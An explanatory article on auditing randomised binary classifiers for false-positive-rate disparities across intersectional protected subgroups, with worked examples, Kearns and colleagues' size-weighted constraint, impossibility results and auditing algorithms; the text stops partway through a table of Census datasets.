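# Auditing randomised classifiers for false-positive disparities across protected subgroups

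## False positives, protected subgroups and randomised classifiers

A binary classifier is a rule that uses an organisation's records about a person to assign one of two labels, 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). A bank may use one to identify applicants likely to default, and a tax office may use one to identify claims worth investigating. Every classifier makes mistakes, and an auditor checking for false-positive disparities looks for groups whose members wrongly receive the positive label more often than other people do.

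False-positive rates are easy to compare across broad groups, such as women or Black people. Combinations of these groups are harder to check because there are so many. A classifier can have the same false-positive rate for men as for women, and the same for each race, while wrongly flagging every innocent Black man and no innocent Black woman. Since 2018, a line of research has treated the problem as a game between a learner that builds the classifier and an auditor that searches for the subgroup with the worst disparity. The resulting classifier is usually randomised, meaning that it applies one of several ordinary rules, chosen at random.

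### The false-positive rate

Each person has a true label (whether they defaulted) and a label that the classifier assigns. The two labels can combine in four ways.

| | Classifier says 1 | Classifier says 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **True label 1** | true positive | false negative |
| **True label 0** | false positive | true negative |

The false-positive rate (FPR) uses only the bottom row:

FPR = false positives / (false positives + true negatives).

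The false positive rate is the share of negatives (people whose true label is 0) whom the classifier labels positive. Formally, it is Pr[D(X) = 1 | y = 0], where X is a person's recorded attributes, y is the true label and D(X) is the classifier's decision. The calculation leaves out people whose true label is 1.

By convention, "positive" means the thing the organisation is looking for, which is often something bad, such as fraud, default or a future crime. A false positive is then a person who has done nothing wrong but bears the consequences. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a British case. HMRC, the UK tax authority, compared Child Benefit records with airline travel data to find claimants who had moved abroad. In the first rollout, from August 2025, it opened enquiries on 23,794 claimants and suspended their payments at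 once. It later cleared 59% of the cases, either because the claimants proved eligible or because payroll records took them out of the exercise. Some claimants reported a sudden loss of income and demands for repayment. Claimants who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

That 59% is a share of the people HMRC flagged, whereas a false-positive rate (FPR) is a share of everyone who was eligible, flagged or not. About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, nearly all of them presumably entitled to it, and 59% of 23,794 is about 14,000, so the FPR was around 0.2%, or one eligible family in 500. An official deciding how far to trust a flag needs the 59%. Auditors compare FPRs across groups, and these measure an eligible family's chance of losing payments.

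Errors can be concentrated in one subgroup even when the overall rate is low. The National Audit Office found that the errors particularly affected residents of Northern Ireland, because people who flew out from there and came home through Ireland, over the land border, appeared in the data never to have returned. Calculating a false-positive rate for Northern Ireland would require the number of eligible claimants there as well as the number flagged.

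In criminal justice, the typical false positive is a defendant wrongly flagged as a future offender. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* made the false-positive rate famous by reporting rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants under one commercial risk score. Whether fairness requires equal rates is disputed. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal rates are not directly relevant to fairness, partly because a calibrated score (one whose stated risks match the actual frequencies in each group) must produce unequal rates whenever the groups differ in how common the predicted outcome is. A disparity shows which innocent people bear more of the errors, which is worth knowing on either view, but it does not by itself prove that anyone did wrong.

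### Protected attributes, marginal groups and subgroups

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine, including age, disability, race, religion or belief, and sex. A marginal group, such as all women or all Black people, is defined by a single protected attribute. The word "marginal" comes from the margins of a table, where the row and column totals go.

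A subgroup is any set of people defined by a yes-or-no rule on the protected attributes. The simplest subgroups are marginal groups, which are defined by a single attribute. Rules can also combine attributes, as with Black women or disabled men under 30, or add up points for several attributes and include everyone whose total is above a threshold. The auditor has to choose in advance which rules to allow, and the set of allowed rules is called the subgroup class, G.

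The class of subgroups, G, grows quickly with the number of protected attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 20 groups defined by a single attribute and 1,024 defined by all ten, plus those defined by some number in between. But G cannot contain every possible set of people. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu, 2018) points out that any imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the people it misclassifies, so an auditor who can define that group after the fact will always find a violation. Restricting G to structured rules on protected attributes gives a violation some meaning.

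Attention to combinations of protected characteristics is recent. In Britain, for example, section 14 of the *Equality Act 2010* covers discrimination because of two characteristics together, so a Black woman relying on it would not need to show discrimination because of race or sex separately. As of April 2026, the section had not come into force.

### Eight hundred people

A small example with 800 people shows the problem with marginal groups. The population is divided into four cells of 200: Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each cell has 100 positives and 100 negatives. The classifier uses only race and sex, and labels Black men and white women positive and everyone else negative.

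| Group | Negatives | False positives | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Black women | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| White men | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| White women | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| All men | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All women | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All Black people | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All white people | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Everyone | 400 | 200 | 50% |

An auditor who checked only the four marginal groups would find identical false-positive rates (FPRs), even though each group consists of one cell with an FPR of 100% and one with an FPR of 0%.

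Kearns and colleagues, who devised the example in terms of proportions of a population, named the pattern "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a wanted result. Their follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), uses a blue and green population and describes such a classifier as "packing its unfairness into structured subgroups". The researchers stress that, despite the name, the pattern can arise without malicious intent.

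Equal marginal FPRs can hide large differences between subgroups. Suppose the four cells formed by sex and race contain equal numbers of negatives, so each marginal group's FPR is the average of its two cells' rates. Suppose also that men and women have the same FPR, and that Black and white people do too. Adding the two equations shows that Black men must have the same FPR as white women, and it follows that Black women must have the same FPR as white men. The gap between these two pairs can still be anything from zero to 100 percentage points.

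This classifier gets 400 of the 800 people wrong, which is no better than a coin flip. The example proves that marginal equality does not imply subgroup equality, but only data can show whether classifiers that people would want to use behave this way.

### What to call equal false-positive rates

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines "equalised odds" as the requirement that a classifier's decision be statistically independent of the protected attribute, given the person's true label. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that groups must have equal false-positive rates and equal true-positive rates (the share of people with true label 1 whom the classifier labels positive). The paper also defines a weaker notion, "equal opportunity", which requires only equal true-positive rates.

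Kearns and colleagues use "equal opportunity" to mean equality of false-positive rates, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) attributes that meaning to Hardt and colleagues. Hardt and colleagues define it as equality of true-positive rates, but the slip is less serious than it looks because reversing the labels turns one requirement into the other. They use label 1 for the advantaged outcome, such as repaying a loan, so equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan in every group. If label 1 stands for default instead, the people who would repay become the negatives, refusing them a loan becomes a false positive, and the same requirement becomes equality of false-positive rates. Readers therefore need to know what label 1 stands for before comparing results on "equal opportunity".

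*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) avoids this ambiguity with the term "predictive equality", which means that among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime if released, courts detain the same share of each race. A plainer term is false-positive parity, which requires each subgroup's false-positive rate to be close to the overall rate. Each subgroup's gap from the overall rate is weighted by the subgroup's size, so gaps in very small subgroups count for less.

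None of the alternatives would let a marginal audit detect the disparity in the 800-person example, because the problem lies in which groups the audit compares. The true-positive rate is also 50% in every marginal group, so the classifier satisfies equalised odds for men and women and for Black and white people. It also labels half of each group positive, so it satisfies statistical parity, which requires equal shares of positive labels.

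### Randomised classifiers

A randomised classifier, D, is a probability distribution over ordinary classifiers. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) describe the procedure in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*: to make a decision, one draws a classifier h with probability D(h) and applies it. A person's chance of receiving the positive label, 1, is therefore the total probability of the classifiers that would give them that label.

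Randomisation widens the choice of classifiers. Deterministic classifiers come in discrete alternatives, so a strict parity requirement may rule out all the useful ones. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives a small example in which the only deterministic classifiers that satisfy statistical parity label everyone positive or everyone negative, and each is wrong half the time. A randomised classifier satisfies the same requirement with an error of 3/8.

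False-positive rates behave very simply under mixing. The FPR of a randomised classifier is the average of its members' FPRs, weighted by their probabilities:

FPR(D) = Σ D(h) · FPR(h), summing over the classifiers h in the mixture.

A true negative's chance of being labelled positive is the sum of D(h) over the members h that label them positive. FPR(D) is the average of this chance over all true negatives. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, we can average over these people separately for each h, which gives FPR(h), and then add the results with weights D(h). The same argument holds within any subgroup.

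Suppose D uses the classifier from the 800-person example with probability 0.6 and, with probability 0.4, a classifier that labels all men positive and all women negative. Black men have an FPR of 100% under both classifiers, and so under D. The FPR under D is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40% for white men, 60% for white women and 0% for Black women. For men as a whole, the formula gives 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70%, which is the average of 100% and 40%.

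This works because the denominator stays fixed. True labels and protected attributes determine who counts as a negative in a subgroup, and the draw of h changes neither. The share of flagged people who were innocent, like the 59% in the Child Benefit case, has a denominator that varies, because each classifier flags a different set of people. Agarwal and colleagues therefore exclude such measures from their method.

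Mixing classifiers also shows how little can be learned from marginal rates. Suppose D labels everyone positive with probability one half and everyone negative otherwise. Every cell and every marginal group then has an FPR of 50%. The gerrymandered classifier has the same marginal rates, but it concentrates all the false positives on half of the negatives, while D exposes all negatives to the same risk. Averaging can also hide disparities, since classifiers with opposite disparities can cancel each other out in the mixture.

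### The learner and the auditor

The learner chooses D to achieve a low error rate subject to false-positive parity over all of G. It works with complete training records, which contain protected attributes, true labels, and whatever unprotected attributes the classifier may use, such as payment history.

In the model of Kearns and colleagues, the auditor sees only the protected attributes, the true label and the decision for each sampled person. The unprotected attributes are hidden, and the auditor may not know they exist. For example, a credit-scoring company may have bought consumer data that it does not disclose. From this data, the auditor must either name a subgroup whose violation is too large or declare the classifier fair. When the classifier is randomised, each recorded decision is the outcome of one draw, so it does not reveal the person's chance of a positive decision.

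An auditor can compute every false-positive rate in G from three columns of data, which record the decision, the protected attribute and the outcome. Hardt and colleagues call criteria that depend only on the joint distribution of these variables "oblivious", and they prove that quite different causal stories, which people might judge differently, can produce identical distributions. The auditor can therefore establish that a disparity exists and how large it is, but has to look elsewhere for its cause.

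When the contest between learner and auditor is used to train a classifier, both are procedures in the same program. The auditor has access to the mixture and can use each person's exact chance of a positive label. An outside auditor of a system in use lacks this access, and the true labels may be the hardest data to obtain. A court that detains a defendant as dangerous, for example, never finds out what that defendant would have done if released.

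## Equal false-positive rates written as a constraint

To train a classifier under false-positive parity, a designer has to write the requirement as inequalities that a computer can check. The form of these inequalities determines which disparities count as violations, so many of the objections to false-positive parity apply to that form.

### A few fixed groups

For groups fixed in advance, Agarwal and colleagues write fairness requirements as

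Mμ(h) ≤ c.

Here μ(h) is a list of averages describing the classifier h, M is a table of coefficients that turns the averages into comparisons, and c is a list of limits. For parity between men and women, μ(h) contains the FPRs of men, of women and of everyone. Parity requires men's FPR to equal the overall FPR, and women's FPR to equal it too. Agarwal and colleagues split each equality into two inequalities, one for each direction:

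- FPR(men) − FPR(everyone) ≤ c₁
- FPR(everyone) − FPR(men) ≤ c₂
- FPR(women) − FPR(everyone) ≤ c₃
- FPR(everyone) − FPR(women) ≤ c₄

Each line is one row of M, containing a 1, a −1 and a 0. If all four limits are zero, the rates must match exactly. Raising a limit to 0.02 allows a gap of two percentage points in that direction. A designer can set each limit separately. When the rates come from a sample, Agarwal and colleagues add a small amount to each limit to allow for sampling error.

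The same inequalities apply to a randomised classifier D, because its FPRs are weighted averages of its members' FPRs. Calibration and predictive value do not fit this form, because they are measured over groups of people defined by the classifier's own scores or decisions.

Each group adds two inequalities, so the 20 marginal groups defined by ten yes-or-no attributes need 40. If a group can instead be defined by a rule that, for each attribute, requires a yes, requires a no or ignores it, there are 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 groups, excluding the rule that ignores all ten attributes. These groups need 118,096 inequalities. Many of them will be tiny, and a uniform limit of two percentage points would apply equally to a group of ten people and a group of ten thousand.

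### A whole class of subgroups

Kearns and colleagues deal with tiny groups by weighting each gap by the subgroup's size. Let g be a rule in the subgroup class G, with g(x) = 1 when a person with protected attributes x belongs to the subgroup. Their definition uses two quantities:

α(g) = Pr[g(x) = 1 and y = 0]

β(g, D) = |FPR(D) − FPR(D, g)|

The first, α, is the share of the whole population that is both in the subgroup and negative. The second, β, is the gap between the overall FPR and the subgroup's FPR. The classifier D satisfies the constraint with tolerance γ if

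α(g) · β(g, D) ≤ γ for every g in G.

The product on the left is the size-weighted violation. A subgroup whose violation exceeds γ is a certificate that the classifier is unfair in this sense.

In the 800-person example, 100 Black men are negatives, so α is 100/800 = 0.125. Their FPR is 100% and the overall FPR is 50%, so β is 0.5. The violation is 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625. The other three cells have the same violation, while all four marginal groups have a violation of zero.

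The violation is easier to interpret as a count of people. If Black men had the overall FPR of 50%, 50 of them would be false positives. The actual number is 100, an excess of 50, and 50/800 = 0.0625. The size-weighted violation is the subgroup's surplus or shortfall of false positives as a share of the whole population. With a tolerance of 0.01, the number of false positives in each subgroup in G may differ from the number expected at the overall FPR by at most 100 per 10,000 people in the population.

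The scale of γ is deceptive. Kearns and colleagues let it range from 0 to 1, but the violation can never get near 1. If s is the subgroup's share of all negatives, its gap from the overall rate is only (1 − s) times its gap from everyone else's rate, because its own members count towards the overall rate. This gives

violation = Pr[y = 0] · s(1 − s) · |FPR(subgroup) − FPR(everyone else)|.

The product s(1 − s) is at most 1/4. When half the population is negative, as in the example, the violation cannot exceed 0.125, so every classifier satisfies the constraint if the tolerance is 0.125 or higher.

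The maximum possible violation is even smaller when false positives are rare. HMRC wrongly flagged about 14,000 of the 6.9 million families receiving Child Benefit. Even if they had all belonged to one subgroup, the violation could not have exceeded about 0.002. The exercise would therefore have met a tolerance of 0.01, which sounds strict, regardless of which families were wrongly flagged.

### Removing the absolute value

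Because β takes an absolute value, β for a randomised classifier is not the average of its members' βs, and the constraint as written is not linear. Suppose D uses the gerrymandered classifier half the time and its exact reverse the other half. Each has a gap of 0.5 for Black men, but in opposite directions, so the mixture's gap is zero.

Kearns and colleagues restore linearity with two signed functions:

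Φ₊(D, g) = α(g) · [FPR(D) − FPR(D, g)] − γ

Φ₋(D, g) = α(g) · [FPR(D, g) − FPR(D)] − γ

The constraint holds for g when neither function is above zero. The signs are easy to misread because Φ₊ is positive when the subgroup's FPR is too far *below* the overall rate, and Φ₋ is positive when it is too far above. With γ = 0.01, Black men in the example have Φ₋ = 0.0625 − 0.01 = 0.0525 and Φ₊ = −0.0625 − 0.01 = −0.0725. For Black women the two values swap. The functions always sum to −2γ, so a subgroup can break the constraint in only one direction.

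An unusually low FPR in a subgroup counts as a violation, even though its members benefit, because the FPR among everyone else must then be above the overall rate. Black women have 50 fewer false positives than the overall rate implies, so the other 600 people, taken together, have 50 more. Φ₊ for a subgroup therefore equals Φ₋ for its complement. If G contained the complement of every subgroup, one function would be enough. A class made up of combinations such as "Black and female" does not contain "everyone except Black women", so the audit needs both.

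### What one tolerance permits

Dividing the constraint by α(g) shows the largest gap it allows:

β(g, D) ≤ γ / α(g).

This is the linear form used by Agarwal and colleagues, with a separate limit for each subgroup that is looser for smaller subgroups. The table shows the effect of γ = 0.01 in a population of 10,000 with an overall FPR of 20%.

| Negatives in the subgroup | α | Largest gap allowed (percentage points) | FPRs allowed |
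|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.25 | 4 | 16% to 24% |
| 1,250 | 0.125 | 8 | 12% to 28% |
| 500 | 0.05 | 20 | 0% to 40% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 50 | 0% to 70% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 0% to 100% |

A subgroup with 100 negatives gets no protection at all: the classifier could flag every one of them.

Because α counts only negatives, a subgroup's headcount does not determine its limit. In their empirical study, Kearns and colleagues explain a violation of 0.02 as a 20-point disparity "for groups as large as 10% of the population", which is right only if the subgroup's *negatives* make up 10% of the population. About 70% of the US communities in their data were negatives, so a subgroup with 10% of the communities and a typical mix of labels would have α = 0.07. A violation of 0.02 would then mean a gap of about 29 points.

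The distinction matters most when subgroups differ in their base rates (the share of people whose true label is 1). Suppose two subgroups each have 1,000 people in a population of 10,000, one with a base rate of 50% and the other with 20%. The first has 500 negatives and the second has 800, so γ = 0.01 allows them false-positive-rate gaps of 20 and 12.5 percentage points. When subgroups are the same size, innocent people get weaker protection in the one with the higher base rate. In criminal justice, those are often the people an auditor is most worried about.

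### Should small subgroups count for less?

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that weighting by size reduces the protection of minorities, who are often most affected by discrimination. Their example concerns positive decisions in general, but the arithmetic is the same for false-positive rates. If a classifier gives a positive label to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority, the size-weighted violation is 0.175 when the minority is half the population, 0.063 when it is 10%, and about 0.007 when it is 1%. A tolerance of 0.01 would allow the last of these, although the classifier treats the minority identically in all three cases. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) also warns that the weighting may not adequately protect small subgroups.

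A class containing many small subgroups can hide a disparity that affects half the population. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) considers 991 groups, one with 1% of the population and 990 with 0.1% each. Suppose a classifier flags everyone in 495 of the small groups and nobody in the other 495. Each small group's rate is then about 50 percentage points from the overall rate, but the group has so little weight that its violation is at most about 0.0005. An auditor who checked only these 991 groups would find almost nothing wrong. Adding larger subgroups to G helps if the 495 flagged groups share an attribute, because a broader rule will then collect them into one subgroup with a large violation. It does not help a small subgroup whose treatment is unlike that of any larger group containing it.

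Kearns and colleagues defend the weighting on the grounds that nobody can estimate a tiny subgroup's FPR reliably. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) gives the same reason for relaxing its condition as groups shrink. The extreme case is a subgroup of one person. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) points out that one person always belongs entirely to one cluster, and so differs as much as possible from a balanced population. Similarly, a deterministic classifier gives a single innocent person an FPR of either 0% or 100%, so without weights that person could dominate the audit.

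Measures that ignore subgroup size can show a disparity where none exists. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) proposes dividing the lowest subgroup rate by the highest, so that 1 means perfect equality. But if every actual negative has a 20% chance of being misclassified, a subgroup with five negatives has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of containing no false positives. The ratio is then zero, although the classifier treats everyone alike. Foulds and colleagues instead bound the ratio between any two subgroups' probabilities of each decision, and add a statistical prior to stabilise the estimates for small subgroups. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, object that with many protected attributes the prior determines the result.

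The statistical defence justifies the definition for an auditor with a small sample, but not in general. α and β describe the whole population, so the constraint is as loose when the auditor has data on everyone. One per cent of the families receiving Child Benefit is 69,000 families. An agency with all their records could measure that subgroup's FPR to within a fraction of a percentage point, yet a tolerance of 0.01 would give the subgroup no protection.

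The weighting is also steeper than sampling error requires. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people sampled. If one subgroup has a twenty-fifth as many negatives as another, its estimated FPR is about five times as uncertain, but the constraint allows it a gap 25 times as large. Sampling error alone would justify weighting by roughly the square root of α.

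*Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (2019) treats weighting by size as one option among several. Another is a cut-off, which gives full weight to every subgroup above a minimum size and none to the rest. With enough data, a cut-off could protect a 1% subgroup as strictly as a 25% one. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* proposes a limit that is allowed to fail for a chosen share of the population, so whoever sets it must say how many people they are willing to leave out. Weighting by size involves the same kind of decision, but less visibly. Foulds and colleagues accept that weighting by size could be defended on utilitarian grounds, because reducing unfairness for a large group helps more people, but that argument is ethical and unrelated to estimation.

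### Which subgroups, and can a classifier satisfy them all?

Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, see no clear point at which to stop adding attributes, but also no good moral reason to ignore intersections. A survey might offer 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which makes 2,520 combinations even without sex or age. They also warn that a thousand or more constraints could make the optimisation problem "suboptimal or infeasible".

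The constraints can reduce accuracy, but they can always be met if the learner can choose a constant classifier, as Kearns and colleagues assume. Labelling everyone 0 gives every subgroup an FPR of 0%, and labelling everyone 1 gives every subgroup an FPR of 100%, so both classifiers have a violation of zero for any G and any γ. Even an organisation that must flag a fixed share of people, say 10%, can meet the constraints by flagging everyone with probability 0.1. Such a classifier is useless, and labelling everyone positive would achieve equality only by making innocent people worse off.

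Mixing a classifier with a constant one gives an upper bound on the accuracy lost to the constraint. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 15% and a worst violation of 0.02, and the better of the two constant classifiers has an error rate of 30%. Using each with probability one half halves every subgroup's gap, because a constant classifier has the same false-positive rate in every subgroup. The worst violation falls to 0.01 and the error rate rises to 22.5%. The best randomised classifier with γ = 0.01 therefore has an error rate of at most 22.5%, however many subgroups there are.

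The number of subgroups is also a poor guide to how hard the constraints are to meet. Němeček and colleagues trained classifiers on US Census data, including one dataset where combinations of 12 protected attributes gave 56 million subgroups. Their program trains a classifier, looks for a subgroup that violates the limit, adds a constraint for that subgroup and trains again. It never needed more than 47 constraints, and accuracy fell only modestly compared with unconstrained training. Size-weighting also removes many combinations. With γ = 0.01, a subgroup can break the constraint only if its negatives exceed 1% of the population. The 2,520 combinations do not overlap, so fewer than 100 of them could break it.

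Wu and colleagues' moral question is harder to answer. In Kearns and colleagues' approach, the designer picks the protected attributes and a type of rule, which together determine G, so nobody has to list the intersections that matter. Law can supply the attributes but does not supply the type of rule, and different types give different results. In the 800-person example, the worst violation among combinations of race and sex is 0.0625. If G also contained the subgroup "Black men and white women", the worst violation would be 0.125, the highest possible.

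The two main candidates for G are conjunctions, such as "Black and female and over 60", and linear rules, which apply a threshold to a points total. Kearns and colleagues use linear rules in their experiments. Němeček and colleagues prefer conjunctions because a linear rule can pick out parts of several groups, which makes it harder to say who is being treated badly or to design help for them. Every conjunction of yes-or-no attributes can also be written as a linear rule, so the linear class is stricter, and a classifier that meets the constraint for linear rules also meets it for conjunctions, possibly with lower accuracy. In their empirical study, Kearns and colleagues also see a case for keeping G fairly simple so that people can understand what the subgroups represent. The designer must still decide which groups deserve protection and state that choice in a form others can dispute.

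### The conflict with equal predictive value

A constant classifier satisfies false-positive parity but may fail other fairness requirements, such as equal predictive value, which means that a flag is equally reliable in every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity that shows when the two requirements conflict.

Let p be a group's base rate, PPV its positive predictive value (the share of flagged people whose true label is 1) and FNR its miss rate (the share of positives whom the classifier fails to flag). In a group of N people:

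1. There are pN positives, and the classifier catches pN(1 − FNR) of them.
2. These true positives are a share PPV of everyone flagged, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive.
3. The number of false positives is therefore pN(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. Dividing by the (1 − p)N negatives gives the false-positive rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV) / PPV] · (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same miss rate, the last two factors are equal. The FPRs can then differ only because of p/(1 − p), and they must differ whenever the base rates do, unless the classifier makes no false positives or catches no one. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with a predictive value of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both:

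| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Positives | 500 | 300 |
| Positives flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Negatives | 500 | 700 |
| Negatives flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 70% | 70% |
| FPR | 30% | about 13% |

Flagged people are equally likely to be actual positives in both groups, and the classifier catches the same share of positives in each, but an actual negative in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Chouldechova applied the identity to the COMPAS risk score, using data in which the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

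The identity rules out only all three equalities holding together, so the groups can have equal false-positive rates and equal predictive values if their miss rates differ. To bring group A's FPR down to group B's 13% while keeping its predictive value at 0.7, the classifier would have to miss 70% of group A's positives instead of 30%. Or it could keep the miss rate at 30% if about 84% of its flags in group A were correct. That would require better information about group A, which the designer may not have.

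Allowing a tolerance reduces the conflict. The overall FPR in the table is 240/1,200 = 20%. Group A has α = 500/2,000 = 0.25 and a gap of 10 percentage points, so its violation is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. Group B's violation is the same. The classifier therefore satisfies the constraint at a tolerance of 0.03 but not at 0.01.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone turns them into yes-or-no decisions. They consider three conditions:

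- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, 30% are positives, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: negatives have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: positives have the same average score in both groups.

By the theorem, a score can satisfy all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If negatives have an average score of u and positives have an average score of v, then (1 − p)u + pv = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)u = p(1 − v). With the base rates in the table, u = 1 − v in group A and 0.7u = 0.3(1 − v) in group B. If u and v are the same in both groups, the only solution is u = 0 and v = 1, so every negative scores 0 and every positive scores 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also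 show that approximate versions of the three conditions require approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction, so allowing a small tolerance does not remove the conflict.

Balance for the negative class generalises equal FPRs, but it compares average scores. Two groups of innocent people can have the same average score and still have different shares above a threshold. The theorem therefore does not directly apply to FPRs at a particular threshold, which Chouldechova's identity covers.

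The theorems show that a designer must give something up, but they don't settle what that should be. Chouldechova's argument for considering error rates depends on the consequences of being flagged. If everyone flagged as high risk gets the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum, the average extra penalty for innocent members of group A is the difference in FPRs times the difference in penalties. With the rates in the table and penalties of 0 and 12 months, that average is about two months. Where a high-risk label brings help, such as a place on a treatment programme, the same gap could be an advantage for group A.

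*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) defends equal error rates because of their effect on incentives. Someone deciding whether to offend has reason to compare the chance of being flagged if they do with the chance if they don't. In the table, offending raises that chance from 30% to 70% in group A and from 13% to 70% in group B. The incentive not to offend is therefore weaker in group A (40 points, against 57 in group B), which could help to keep its base rate high. However, this argument supports equalising both error rates, and false-positive parity equalises only one of them.

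### Do error rates measure unfairness at all?

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel reject the choice between the criteria that conflict in the impossibility theorems, because they consider all of them flawed. They propose estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying the same threshold to everyone. The threshold depends on costs and benefits. For example, if preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, a court should detain people whose risk is at least 50%.

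A rule like this usually produces unequal FPRs. Suppose everyone has a true risk of either 20% or 60%, and the court detains those at 60%. In group A, 500 people are at each level. In group B, 800 are at 20% and 200 are at 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk people who would not offend (detained) | 200 | 80 |
| Low-risk people who would not offend (released) | 400 | 640 |
| FPR | 33% | 11% |

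The court treats any two people with the same risk alike, but group A's FPR is three times group B's because more of its members are above the threshold. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. An average over everyone on one side of a threshold depends on how far those people are from it, as well as on where it is. To equalise the rates, the court would have to release some people in group A at 60% risk, or detain some in group B at 20%. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this can harm both groups, especially since the victims of violent crime often belong to the offender's own community.

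An FPR can also fall without anyone being treated better. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) notes that police could lower it by arresting more innocent people whom the classifier then labels low risk. If they arrested another 1,200 such people from group A, that group's FPR would fall to 200/1,800, or 11%, and match group B's. The same 200 innocent people would still be detained, and 1,200 more would have been arrested.

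Foulds and colleagues reply that the infra-marginality argument takes differences in risk as given, when poverty, racism and mass incarceration may have produced them. A rule that follows those differences passes on the earlier injustice. This is a serious point, but it supports false-positive parity less than it may seem to, because Foulds and colleagues want similar outcomes across groups. They consider false-positive constraints weaker for this purpose, since such constraints deal with the reliability of predictions and do not directly correct differences in outcomes.

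Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that if police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same minor offences, a model that predicts arrests will overstate Black people's risk. An FPR computed from the same records is also wrong. Someone arrested because of heavier policing is recorded as a positive, so flagging them counts as a correct prediction and the FPR excludes them. The measured disparity could therefore be smaller than the real one. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting outcomes less prone to this bias, such as arrests for violent crime. Using those outcomes would also make a false-positive audit more trustworthy.

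Their own approach depends on good estimates of risk, which calibration alone does not guarantee. They describe a bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. Its scores can be perfectly calibrated while it refuses loans to creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. With default as the positive label, each of those refusals is a false positive, and a high FPR among minority applicants would give an auditor reason to ask what information the bank left out.

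## Searching the subgroups for the largest violation

The auditor must either return a certificate, meaning a subgroup in G whose size-weighted violation is above the tolerance, or answer "fair". Computing one subgroup's violation is easy, but G may contain millions of subgroups, or infinitely many.

### What an auditing algorithm has to do

Kearns and colleagues define an auditing algorithm using two tolerances, γ and γ′, where γ′ is no larger than γ, and a small allowed probability of failure, δ. A (γ, γ′)-auditing algorithm must meet these conditions for every classifier D:

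- If some subgroup in G has a violation above γ, the algorithm returns a subgroup with a violation above γ′, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- If no subgroup has a violation above γ′, it answers "fair".
- Its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/γ′ and log(1/δ).

Suppose the tolerances γ and γ′ are 0.02 and 0.01. If the worst violation is 0.03, the algorithm has to name a subgroup whose violation is above 0.01, which need not be the worst one. If the worst violation is 0.008, it has to answer "fair". If the worst violation is 0.015, either answer is acceptable. Because of the gap between the tolerances, the algorithm doesn't have to decide borderline cases, which often can't be decided from a random sample.

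*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) calls this task "constructive" auditing. In the easier "non-constructive" version, the algorithm only has to determine whether a violation exists. An organisation that wants to fix its classifier needs the constructive version, because it has to know which people the classifier flags too often.

### Checking every subgroup

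The simplest audit finds the largest violation exactly by computing the violation of every subgroup in G. Each subgroup takes one pass through the data, so the running time is proportional to the number of subgroups and is very short for a few marginal groups.

Conjunctions multiply quickly. A conjunction either fixes the value of an attribute or ignores that attribute, so adding an attribute with k values multiplies the number of possible rules by k + 1. Němeček and colleagues counted the conjunctions in five datasets from the US Census Bureau's 2018 survey of California:

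| Dataset | People | Protected attributes | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 195,665 | 4 | 1,229 |
| Travel time | 172,508 | 6 | 47,339 |
| Mobility | 80,329 | 11 | 11,567,699 |
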